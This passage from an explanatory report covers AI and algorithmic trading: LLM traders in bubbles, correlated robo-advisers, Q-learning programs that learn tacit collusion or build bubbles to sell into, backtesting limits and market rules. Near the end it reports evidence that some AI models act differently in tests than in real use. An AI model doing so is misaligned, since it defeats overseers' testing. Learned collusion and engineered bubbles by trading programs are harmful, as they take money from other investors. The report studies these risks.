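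Bubbles still formed. The AI traders expected recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles many wrote that they were following the trend or planned to sell before it ended. They also sold winners and kept losers, as many human investors do. But they traded closely in line with their forecasts, while human investors often don't act on theirs. That could make a shared forecast more dangerous among AI traders than among people.

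Ouyang and Sui could shrink the bubbles by adding instructions that discouraged such habits, and enlarge the bubbles by encouraging the habits instead. They see this as a possible safeguard. But a broker that gives the same badly worded instruction to all its customers' agents could also push them all in the same direction at once.

Other habits differ from one model to another. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, set up auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which theory predicts six trades per round at a price of $2.00. Traders running on GPT-5.4 kept improving their offers by a cent and waiting for others to give in. They completed only two to four trades per round on average, and in the worst round achieved 36% of the possible gains. Traders running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91% by the fifth round. A trader who holds out may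 do well among people who compromise, but when all the traders run on the same model and hold out, about half of the predicted trades don't happen.

### Similar opinions and simultaneous selling

Kohli built a simulation to find out which kind of similarity matters most when AI manages the savings of many ordinary customers. It uses the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. AI agents manage between 1% and 15% of the market. Each agent assesses the shares, adjusts its customer's portfolio, checks the risk every day and trades.

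The agents' opinions are very similar. Kohli assumes that one company supplies the model for about 80% of customers, as one does for chatbot use worldwide, and that different companies' models partly agree. The average correlation between two customers' opinions is then about 0.49. If N customers have opinions with an average correlation of ρ (rho), their combined demand varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent investors:

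effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten such customers count as about 1.8 independent investors, and a million count as only about 2.0. Dividing the customers equally among very many providers would raise the 2.0 to only 3.5, because the providers' models would still act partly alike.

Yet having fewer providers, so that more customers shared each model, did not change how much the agents' selling could depress the whole market. Kohli measured this effect as the five-day fall caused by the agents that was exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.6% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%.

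This is because most opinions are about which shares are better. If a million customers all come to prefer company A to company B, they sell B and buy A. The two prices move, perhaps by a lot, but the market as a whole hardly does. The whole market falls only if customers move out of shares altogether, and in the simulation they do so mainly because of automatic risk rules.

One such rule keeps a portfolio's volatility at or below a target. Suppose the target for a customer with 60% in shares is 12% a year. If measured volatility doubles from 12% to 24%, the rule halves the customer's shares to 30% of the portfolio. Another rule halves the shareholding after a loss of 15%. Both rules protect the individual customer, but the agents all measure volatility in the same way, so they cut their holdings at about the same time, whichever model they use and whatever it forecasts for the shares.

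Kohli then changed one feature at a time, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | None |
| Opinions tailored much more to each customer | 6% larger |
| Large random variation added to opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller |
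| Varied settings, slower trades and a cap on the agents' trading in turbulent periods | 63% smaller |

The agents' speed also matters. They caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of robo-adviser that acted on the same opinions but reviewed each customer only once a month, on staggered dates.

In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller because they had sold early and begun to buy back before the market reached its lowest point.

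The simulation has important limits. Its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and it includes no bargain hunters who might buy from them or fast traders who might sell ahead of them. The result also follows partly from how Kohli set up the opinions, which are mostly about one share relative to another. The risk rules apply to everything a customer owns, so they unsurprisingly do more to move the whole market.

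Still, real episodes also provide stronger evidence for simultaneous selling as a danger to a whole market than for similar opinions. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that called for selling as prices fell, so they could sell together without agreeing about any company. In August 2007, the quantitative funds' similar holdings became dangerous when the funds all cut their borrowing. The currency programs' correlated strategies did no detectable harm on average, but one of the sharpest moves came when many traders had to close the same position. Rules that force people to sell can cause simultaneous selling, just as software can. Similar opinions are mainly a danger to individual shares, or to the customers who crowd into them.

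The distinction does not hold when a shared opinion is about the whole market. Kohli tested this by making the agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. Share prices fell by about 1.05% when the error affected only the dominant provider, which had about 80% of customers, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. Variety among models therefore protects the market against one provider's mistake. But when the same false news reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2%, and having ten equal providers instead of one dominant one made almost no difference.

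## Can trading algorithms learn to hold back from competing?

Programs can harm a market by selling too much at the same time, but they can also harm it by trading too little. In the $1.00 example, two traders each earn about $11,100 in equilibrium but would earn $12,500 if both bought only 25,000 shares. The extra profit would come from the people who sell to them, because the price would rise by $0.50 instead of $0.67.

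If the traders meet only once, this restraint won't last. A trader who expects the other to buy 25,000 shares does best by buying 37,500. The first trader then earns about $14,060 and the other about $9,400.

Now suppose the same two traders find a similar opportunity every day. Each buys 25 thousand shares as long as the other did so the day before, but if either one buys more, both go back to the equilibrium for good. Breaking ranks then gains a trader about $1,560 once and costs it about $1,390 in every later round. Let δ (delta) be the value today of a dollar of profit one round from now. Restraint pays if:

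1,390 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) > 1,560

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ), so restraint is more profitable if each trader values next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's. Traders who meet every day easily exceed this threshold. With ten traders, the threshold rises to about 75%, because each gets only a tenth of the joint profit and so has more to gain by competing.

Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level by all holding back, without agreement or communication. People may be able to do it too. When US shares still traded in eighths of a dollar, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that market makers avoided the odd eighths, which kept many spreads at a quarter of a dollar or more. According to *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), many saw this finding as evidence of tacit collusion, and it helped bring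 about the switch to decimal prices.

### How a program could learn restraint

The Q-learning programs that withdrew from a mutual fund updated their estimates from the latest payoff alone. The full rule also counts the value of the situation that an action leads to:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Suppose a program in the $1.00 example distinguishes two situations. The market is "calm" if the price rose by no more than $0.50 in the last round, and "high" if it rose by more. Let α, the rate of forgetting, be 0.1 and δ be 0.95. In the high situation, each trader buys 33,300 shares and earns $11,100 a round from then on, which is worth $11,100/(1 − 0.95), or $222,000.

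In a calm market, the program tries buying 37.5 thousand shares, an action it has so far valued at $240,000. It earns $14,060, but the price rises by more than $0.50, so the next situation is high. The new estimate is:

0.9 × $240,000 + 0.1 × ($14,060 + 0.95 × $222,000) ≈ $238,500

Further attempts would reduce the estimate towards $225,000. Buying 25 thousand shares in a calm market is worth $12,500/(1 − 0.95), or $250,000, if the rival does the same. A program with accurate estimates would therefore hold back, even though its code doesn't refer to a rival and it has only recorded that large purchases in calm markets come before poor rounds.

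Holding back works only if each algorithm has learned to retaliate when the other competes, and both start out knowing equally little. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning programs that set the prices of competing products can learn to do this from scratch. Their simulated market had no random disturbances, so an unusual result always meant that a rival had done something different. In financial markets, other traders' orders also move prices, so an unusual result may have nothing to do with the rival.

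### A simulated market with informed programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with such disturbances. A new asset trades in each period, and two Q-learning programs know its value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's average value. A market maker sets the price using records of the last 10,000 periods. Heavy buying by either program raises the price for both.

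Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. With ten possible values and 31 price levels, its table has 46,500 entries. The programs choose mostly at random at first, then do so less and less often. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times and ended a run only after no program had changed its strategy for at least a million periods.

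They measured restraint by where the programs' profit lay between two benchmarks, the profit from competing and the profit of a perfect cartel, in which the programs would act as a single trader:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The result is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the two traders in the $1.00 example earned $12,000 each, the result would be about 0.64.

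With little noise, the measure averaged about 0.75, but the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. In the $1.00 example, even perfect restraint adds only 12.5%. The measure was also high when noise traders placed very large orders, though the restraint there had a different cause, and it was lower in between.

### Punishment when prices are clear

When there is little noise, an unusually high price after good news is a reliable sign that a program has traded heavily. After training, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily for one period. It earned more than usual, and its rival earned less. In the next period, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They then gradually returned to restrained trading.

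Dou and colleagues also disturbed the price with unexpected orders from outside. The smallest disturbance did not change what the programs did next. Three larger ones, of very different sizes, all led to about the same burst of aggressive trading. This pattern fits what economists call a price-trigger strategy, in which traders punish any price beyond a certain threshold. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the profit measure fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the extra profits depended on punishment.

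The programs reach this arrangement in stages, without planning it:

1. While both are choosing mostly at random, aggressive trading earns more on average, so each program learns to trade aggressively whatever the last price was.
2. As they experiment less, their aggressive trades produce extreme prices period after period, and both learn that this situation is worth little.
3. Their estimate for aggressive trading after a calm price then falls too, because it leads to extreme prices. The estimate for restrained trading hardly changes, because the programs seldom use it.
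4. Once restraint has the higher estimate, both switch to it after calm prices. They still trade aggressively after extreme ones.

Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker mainly tries to infer the asset's value from everyone's orders. Informed traders then have to keep their orders small relative to the noise so that the price doesn't reveal what they know, but this also makes it hard to tell from the price whether one of them has stopped holding back. Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger strategies can't sustain restraint in such a market, even among fully rational traders.

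The programs' profits came from the investors who ignored news. With little noise, each program earned about 54 units on average, and those investors lost 108.

### Restraint by mistake when prices are noisy

With a lot of noise, however, the rival did not react at all when Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade heavily, so the threat of punishment could not have been holding the programs back. They traded cautiously because they had wrongly abandoned aggressive strategies after bad luck.

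Suppose a program buys 50,000 shares just as noise traders happen to push the price up by $0.30. This costs the program $15,000, so its estimate for large orders falls and, as in the hot stove effect, it stops placing them. If noise traders had pushed the price down, the program would have kept buying 50,000 shares, and ordinary results would soon have brought the estimate back down. An order for 25,000 shares loses only half as much from the same bad luck, so the program is less likely to stop placing orders of that size.

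The same effect that cost the fund investors money is profitable for the trading programs, because each gains from the other's unnecessary caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence".

It depends heavily on how fast the programs forget. In noisy markets, the profit measure was 0.8 to 0.9 with the fastest forgetting that the researchers tried, but only 0.1 to 0.2 with the slowest, which averages out luck over many more periods. They also paired programs with different rates. The table shows a program's own profit measure when the latest result gets a weight of 10% (fast) or 0.1% (slow):

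| | Rival forgets fast | Rival forgets slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Program forgets fast | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Program forgets slowly | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The slow learner does better whatever the rival uses. It can score above 1 because it takes more than half of the joint profit. If each firm chose its software for this reason, both would end up at 0.2 and most of the restraint would disappear. Dou and colleagues expect the opposite, because programs that could also learn their own rate of forgetting settled on fast rates. Firms might do the same if they kept adjusting their software to each other's, but a firm that tested a slow learner against its rival's current program would see a large gain.

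Both routes to restraint make the market worse for others. In the $1.00 example, two traders who hold back leave the share $0.50 below its true value, compared with $0.33 if they compete. In the simulations, restraint also made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity. Dou and colleagues counted the market as more liquid when the market maker had to absorb less of an unexpected order. More competitors helped. When there was little noise, profits moved towards the competitive level once there were four or more programs, and prices became more accurate.

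### Market makers that stop undercutting too soon

A similar failure appears when programs set prices instead of choosing how much to trade. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had two Q-learning market makers sell a share to one client after another. The share's eventual value was 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client valued the share at its eventual value plus or minus a random personal amount, and bought from the cheaper market maker if the price was low enough. If both market makers charged the same price, they split the sale.

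Clients buy more often when the share is worth 4, so a market maker that charged the average value of 2 would lose money. The break-even price is 2.68. After a million clients, the programs charged an average of 4.97 across 1,000 runs. Their markup over the average value was more than four times what it would be under competition.

When both programs charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average. If one cut its price to 4.9, it would win every sale and earn 0.59. But each program receives only individual results, which at a price of 4.9 are 0, 0.9 or 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.71. The programs tried each price at random only about 90 times, and an average of 90 such results is typically off by about 0.18. Many of those trials also took place while the rival was charging a price other than 5.

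The market-making programs that Colliard and colleagues studied kept no record of past prices, so they couldn't have learned to punish one another. When one program's price was fixed at 5, the other learned to undercut it, and its average price reached 4.9 after about 46,000 clients. A firm that tested its program against a fixed rival would conclude that it competes properly, even though prices stay high when the rival is also learning.

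Prices were much more competitive when the programs never stopped experimenting. However, a firm has little reason to keep its program experimenting. Random prices lose money, and if the program learns to undercut, the rival's program eventually does too and both firms earn less. According to the researchers' summary, *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (HEC Paris, 2026), the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete, and real markets change too quickly to provide that many.

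The programs also passed cost increases on to clients, but not cost decreases. When the researchers briefly raised the gap between the share's two possible values from 4 to 7, which makes informed clients more costly to serve, the average markup rose from about 3 to nearly 4 within a few hundred clients. When they cut the gap to 1, the markup did not change. A program tries another price when its current one stops earning money, but keeps its current price when earnings rise.

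### Why a smaller price step can widen spreads

Exchanges set a minimum price step, called the tick. A smaller tick should make competition fiercer, because a market maker can win the whole sale with a smaller price cut. For this reason US regulators have cut the tick from a cent to half a cent for some shares, according to HEC Paris.

A smaller tick also gives a learning program more prices to try. In Colliard and colleagues' simulations, each program experimented about 12,500 times, which gives roughly:

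| Tick | Possible prices | Random trials per price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 139 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 1,399 | 9 |

Reducing the tick from 1 to 0.1 widened the average spread, because the programs had too few trials to discover that undercutting was profitable. Reducing it below 0.1 narrowed the spread slightly. When the researchers let the programs experiment more as the number of prices grew, so that each price got the same number of trials, a smaller tick narrowed the spread, as regulators would hope.

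*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* reports that a smaller tick reduced trading costs but slowed learning in its market-making simulations. Both studies found slower learning, so the effect of a new tick probably depends on whether firms retrain their programs after the change.

### Building a bubble together

The programs described so far react to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since added planning, which lets a program predict how its current trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes programs that learned to act together, first creating a bubble and then selling out.

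Their market includes feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs, but they face limits that keep them from fully correcting the price. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.50. The programs keep buying after the price passes $10.50. Feedback traders follow, and the price reaches $11.00. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to $10.50. The programs can do the reverse after bad news.

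This is harder to sustain than trading less. At $11.00, each program has an incentive to sell at once rather than wait, because the first to sell gets the best price. Punishment is also weak if the bubble never grows large, because there is little profit to take away from a program that didn't cooperate. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that programs without planning did not behave this way.

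The fall in price is part of how these programs make money, whereas no program depended on a fall in May 2010. Dou reports that the programs settle on this strategy when feedback trading is strong. The strategy would work less well if feedback traders learned from their losses, as people did in the laboratory markets with news. But the language models in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected recent price rises to continue. If many retail customers used such models to trade, those customers could become the feedback traders that this strategy relies on.

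### Is it collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's first paper. Brown argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, yet the researchers say there is no "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, whereas the law usually looks for agreement or intent. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and if any of them could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating from the group's behaviour. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of collusion, which doesn't change how much investors lose.

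Brown's title also claims that this is normal market behaviour. Some caution is normal. A lone trader in the $1.00 example buys 50 thousand shares instead of 100 thousand to avoid raising the price too far. But the competitive benchmark already allows for this caution, so caution can't explain profits above the benchmark, or why those extra profits vanished when the programs could no longer observe the previous price.

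Brown's objection is more convincing when the market is noisy. Programs that have given up on large orders after bad luck aren't responding to one another, so "collusion" is an odd name for their failure to learn. Colliard and colleagues' market-making programs fail in much the same way, yet the researchers say that tacit collusion does not explain the high prices. The distinction matters for preventing the harm, because hiding past prices would stop programs from punishing one another but would not help programs that have learned too little.

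### Would it happen outside a simulation?

In a workshop discussion titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) says that Dou, Goldstein and Ji study how trading programs behave "once learning has stabilized" and whether this matches economic theory. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilise. At one period per second, day and night, the shortest run would take nearly eight months and the longest almost 1,600 years.

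A firm could train its program in a simulator instead. Dou and colleagues needed at most six hours on 400 processor cores for each experiment. But the program would learn to hold back against simulated rivals, and real rivals may not retaliate in the same way, or at all. This is a serious objection to restraint that depends on the threat of punishment, but less of a problem for restraint by mistake, which comes from learning too little.

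The programs are also very simple. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that real trading systems may not rely on Q-learning, but they tested several variations. Programs with access to more past information earned more with price-trigger strategies. The two programs still held back when they forgot at different rates, and when the market maker used Q-learning too. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how fast the programs forgot and how long they experimented. With little noise, the profit measure ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the headline figure of 0.75 is near the top of the range.

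Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because a program has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This is a good argument about the program, but the simulated market still differs from a real one. In each simulation, the same few programs meet for millions of periods and no newcomer arrives. In the $1.00 example, a newcomer who finds two traders buying 25 thousand shares each does best by also buying 25 thousand. The price then rises by $0.75 and each of the three earns $6,250, the same as if they had been competing from the start. A profitable arrangement in a real market would attract such newcomers, unless few firms have the necessary information.

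A market's rules can matter as much as its programs. Colliard and colleagues cite Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), who found that Q-learning programs bid less competitively in auctions where the winner pays its own bid than in those where it pays the second-highest bid. This finding and the results on slow forgetting, continued experimentation and extra competitors suggest that learning programs can learn to hold back from competing but are far from certain to do so.

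### Petrol stations and trading records

The closest real-world test comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing software in the late 2010s. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023) had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had apparently switched. This pattern is easier to explain by mutual restraint than by better pricing at one station.

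Petrol stations can learn to hold back more easily than traders, though, because they display their prices on large signs, face the same few rivals every day and rarely see a new station open nearby. A trader usually sees only prices and anonymous orders, and new rivals can enter the market without building anything. The petrol study therefore makes learned restraint more believable in general but offers little evidence of how common it is in finance.

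No trading data yet show algorithms learning to hold back from competing. Researchers can't look for this directly because, as Goldstein points out, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, so learning programs have reached the market. Dou and colleagues report a remark by Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but write that the mechanism remains unclear.

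The closest match in trading records comes from Canada, where Brogaard and Garriott (2019) found that spreads on shares narrowed gradually as more high-frequency market makers arrived. In standard theory, two competitors are enough to bring prices down to the competitive level, so later arrivals should make no difference. In Colliard and colleagues' simulations, spreads also fell gradually as the number of programs rose from two to ten. But the newcomers in Canada may have been faster or had lower costs than the firms already there, which would narrow spreads even if no program had learned anything.

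In the London races, firms competed for trades worth less than £2 on average, which suggests that they were not holding back. But they were racing to react to signals that several of them could see, whereas the speculators in the simulations hold back when trading on information that only they have, so firms could do both at once. To repeat the petrol-station test on an exchange, researchers would need to know or infer when each firm's software began to learn from its own trades.

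## Can competing algorithms be tested and regulated one at a time?

Before a fund lets a new trading program use real money, it usually tests the program on past prices, which traders call backtesting. The program receives the prices of a past day in order and decides when to buy and sell, and a computer adds up what it would have earned. Backtesting is better for testing forecasts than orders, because the traders in the historical data can't respond to the program's orders.

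Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared this kind of test with one in which the other traders do respond. In the first test, called market replay, a program resubmitted an hour of recorded orders for one company's stock at their original times. A second program then sent one large market order, for twice as many shares as were available at the best price. They tried this at 100 different moments for purchases and 100 for sales. Each order moved the price at once, but the price then drifted back towards its recorded path, and after sales it returned completely.

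A test that replays recorded market data will almost inevitably miss how trades made during the test would have changed later orders. If a seller in the recording offered 100 shares at $10.02 at 9:46, the same offer arrives at 9:46 in the test, even if somebody in the test has just bought every share available at that price.

For the other test, Balch and colleagues filled a simulated market with 100 simple programs that chose at random whether to buy or sell and set their prices from rough estimates of the share's value. They ran each simulation once with a large order and once without it, using the same random numbers, so any difference came from the order. This time the price moved to a new level and stayed there. The programs that had traded with the large order now held different numbers of shares, which changed what they would pay for the next one. Some programs also accepted the current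 price instead of holding out for a better one, so a change in price changed what they did.

The difference matters to anyone who trades more than once. In the earlier order-book example, a customer bought 250 shares for $2,506.50 and raised the cheapest offer by a cent. Suppose a fund sends ten such orders, a minute apart. If the book refills after each one, as it tends to in a replay, the ten orders cost $25,065. If each order instead raises every price by a cent permanently, the second costs $2.50 more than the first, the third $5.00 more, and so on. The total rises by $112.50, or about 0.45%, which is about fifteen times the cost of an average trade in London in 2015.

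A program that learns from replays of past trading may also learn tricks that can't work. For example, it might learn to buy heavily at 9:45 and sell to someone who bought at 9:50 in the recording. In a real market, its own buying might have raised the price and kept that buyer away.

Balch and colleagues would not say which test is more realistic, because nobody can observe what a real market would have done without the order. A lasting effect agrees better with existing models of price impact. But their two tests used different markets and order sizes, so the results show how much the choice of test can matter but don't measure how wrong a typical backtest is.

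### Choosing the other traders

Simulators now copy how an exchange works quite closely. ABIDES, which Balch and colleagues used, keeps time to the nanosecond and accounts for network delays and the time a program takes to compute. Earlier simulated markets had already reproduced some well-known statistical patterns, such as the clustering of turbulent periods. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with an order book, dividends and partially filled orders, and used language models as the traders. The models followed their strategies consistently.

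The hard part of testing a trading program in a simulator is choosing the other traders. In the $1.00 example, a program that always buys 50 thousand shares earns $25,000 with no rivals and loses $25,000 against two copies of itself. Even if the simulator reproduced the order book perfectly, the program's developer would still have to guess which rivals to include.

A simulator that matches the statistics of real prices may still have unrealistic traders, because very different populations can produce the same patterns. Galla and Farmer, for example, found bursts of large changes in a two-player game with no prices. A simulator that appears accurate on ordinary days may also be inaccurate on extreme ones, when traders reach limits that they normally stay well inside.

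Central banks have begun to build their own simulators. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, announced one in June that it runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (*Project Logos*, 2026). It will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on language models, under the same conditions. According to a BIS outline, the project's aims include finding what makes the agents act alike and trying out ways to change their behaviour. The announcement included no results.

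Language models may also be harder to test in simulations than simpler programs are. Goldstein argued that simulations should be taken seriously because a program has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learner, which receives only numbers, but a language model reads text that could indicate it is being tested. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, referred to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A trading agent that did so could pass a simulation with entirely realistic rivals and still behave unexpectedly in the market.

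### What the records leave out

To put the right rivals into a simulator, a researcher would need to know who trades and how, but exchanges publish orders and trades without names. Researchers could separate fast traders from slow ones in London, Chicago and New York only because a regulator or an exchange gave them records that others can't see. Without such access, researchers have to infer who uses what, as Meng and Chen did from advisers' brochures.

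Regulators know more, but their information has gaps too. The transaction report format that the EU introduced in 2018 has one field for the person or algorithm at the firm responsible for an investment decision, and another for the person or algorithm that carried it out. Each firm makes up its own codes for its algorithms, so two firms that rent the same language model would report unrelated codes, and a regulator could not detect monoculture from these reports.

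Retail agents are even harder to observe. When a customer approves a trade that Claude drafted, the decision is legally the customer's, and the trade looks like any other customer's order. Trade records also omit the drafts that customers rejected, so nobody outside the broker can tell whether requiring approval changes what agents do or whether customers accept every draft.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), a summary of the Bank of England's latest assessment, notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. That would help decide who should answer for a loss. To detect crowding, regulators would also need each model's name and version, collected in the same form from every firm.

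### Rules for each firm

Most rules on trading software apply to each firm separately. The main one in the US is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders. The rule requires brokers' systems to check orders automatically before they reach the market, and to reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake.

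This kind of rule suits failures like Knight Capital's. A limit on the total value of its orders would have stopped the faulty server early, whatever the fault was, without anyone needing to know about other firms. But the rule was already in force when Knight's server failed in 2012, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. Citigroup's controls in 2022 stopped only part of the mistaken order.

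The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, took effect in January 2018 and covers testing in more detail. A firm must test a new algorithm away from live trading. It must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Once the algorithm is trading, staff must monitor it in real time, and the firm must have a "kill" function that can cancel all the firm's outstanding orders at once.

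A firm can run all of those checks alone. RTS 6 also requires it to ensure that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading, which is much harder to check because the algorithm's effect depends on who else is in the market. The mutual fund's selling program in May 2010 would have met this requirement in a market with plenty of long-term buyers.

Limits on individual firms can't rule out a crash, either, because many firms can sell at once. If every firm were limited to 2,000 contracts, seventeen firms selling that many at the same time would still create the same imbalance as in the 2010 crash, although each order would be less than 3% of the size of the fund's.

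Some safeguards even make firms act together. *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), by Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues that nobody can make trading programs based on deep learning fully predictable, so they need internal loss limits and a person who can switch them off. These safeguards are sensible for each firm. In Kohli's simulation, however, risk rules of this kind caused most of the simultaneous selling, and varying their settings cut the worst falls by about half. A regulator that wrote the same loss limit into every firm's rules would remove that variety.

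Hall also insisted that a manager who chooses a complex program over a simple one is responsible for any effects of the extra complexity. That gives firms a reason to understand their own software, but a manager can't be expected to understand a competitor's.

### Halts and price bands

Market-level rules act on prices or on the order of trading, so they work without anyone having to know which programs are present.

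| Rule | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Stops trading for a set time after a large move | Buyers who withdraw during a fast fall |
| Price band | Blocks trades too far from the recent average price | Trades at absurd prices |
| Delay | Holds up incoming orders briefly | Sniping of outdated offers |
| Frequent batch auction | Collects orders and trades them together at one price | Sniping and spending on speed |

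A trading halt gives people time to find out whether a price fall reflects real news, and buyers time to return. US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the day. The most encouraging example is the five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010, after which prices recovered, although the recovery may have had other causes.

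Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that halts can also make people hurry to trade before they are locked in. Suppose a fund can sell its shares slowly at a cost of 0.1% or at once at a cost of 0.5%. If a halt interrupts the slow sale, the fund expects to lose a further 2%. Selling at once is cheaper if the chance of a halt is above 20%, because 20% of 2% equals the extra 0.4% that selling at once costs. As the price approaches the threshold for a halt, that chance grows, more funds decide to hurry, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

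The best-known case is from China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies, and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first day of trading under the rule and again three days later, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who had not sold by the end of the first halt had good reason to sell at once, before the market closed. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons that week, so the halts don't explain the whole decline.

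The US thresholds are further apart. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days and never reached 13%. A review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. But the episode shows that halts don't always set off a rush like China's.

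Price bands, which the US began introducing in 2013, work on one share at a time. For most large companies, they block trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. In 2010, Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent. A 5% band would at first have blocked any trade below about $38.

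But bands can cause trouble when many shares move together. On August 24, 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were funds like SPY. Arbitrageurs can't safely keep such a fund's price in line with the shares it holds if the fund or some of those shares have stopped trading. Several funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Each pause followed the rule, but the rule didn't account for the links between securities.

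### Delays and batch auctions

A short delay protects standing offers from sniping. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Many offers on IEX automatically follow the best price on other exchanges. If that price rises, IEX can update those offers before a faster trader's order arrives.

The Canadian exchange Alpha went further in 2015. It imposed a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accept an offer, but not on orders that only post one, so market makers could withdraw their offers while a sniper's order waited. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha gained while trading conditions on other exchanges got worse, but Lisa Anderson and colleagues, in a study for the Bank of Canada, found no evidence that trading costs changed in the market as a whole. If Chen's team is right, a delay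 on one exchange moves some of the sniping to other exchanges, and a regulator would have to look at all of them together.

Frequent batch auctions, which Budish and colleagues proposed, remove most of the reward for speed. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, then trades them all at the price where supply meets demand. Orders that arrive early in the interval have no advantage over later ones.

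In the earlier sniping example, news raises a share's value to $10.10 while a market maker still offers 100 shares at $10.02. Suppose the market maker needs 0.2 milliseconds to react and a faster firm needs only 0.1. Under continuous trading, the faster firm wins every time. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, it can win only if the news arrives between 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even then, a second fast firm would bid against it. If both bid up to $10.10 for the 100 shares, the auction price is $10.10, so the market maker loses nothing and neither bidder gains.

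Evidence from real markets is more limited than the theory. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, but the pandemic disrupted markets that same month, so it is hard to compare trading before and after. Some European exchanges run frequent auctions alongside continuous trading, but these receive only the orders that traders choose to send there, so they can't show what would happen if a whole market switched to auctions. The best estimate of the possible gain is still that London trading would be about 17% cheaper without races, with the uncertainty described earlier.

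Auctions would help less in a crash. If a fund has to sell 75,000 contracts and few people want to buy them, the price will be low in an auction too. Ending sniping might encourage market makers to offer more shares, but there would still be limits on how much they could hold.

### What regulators have said

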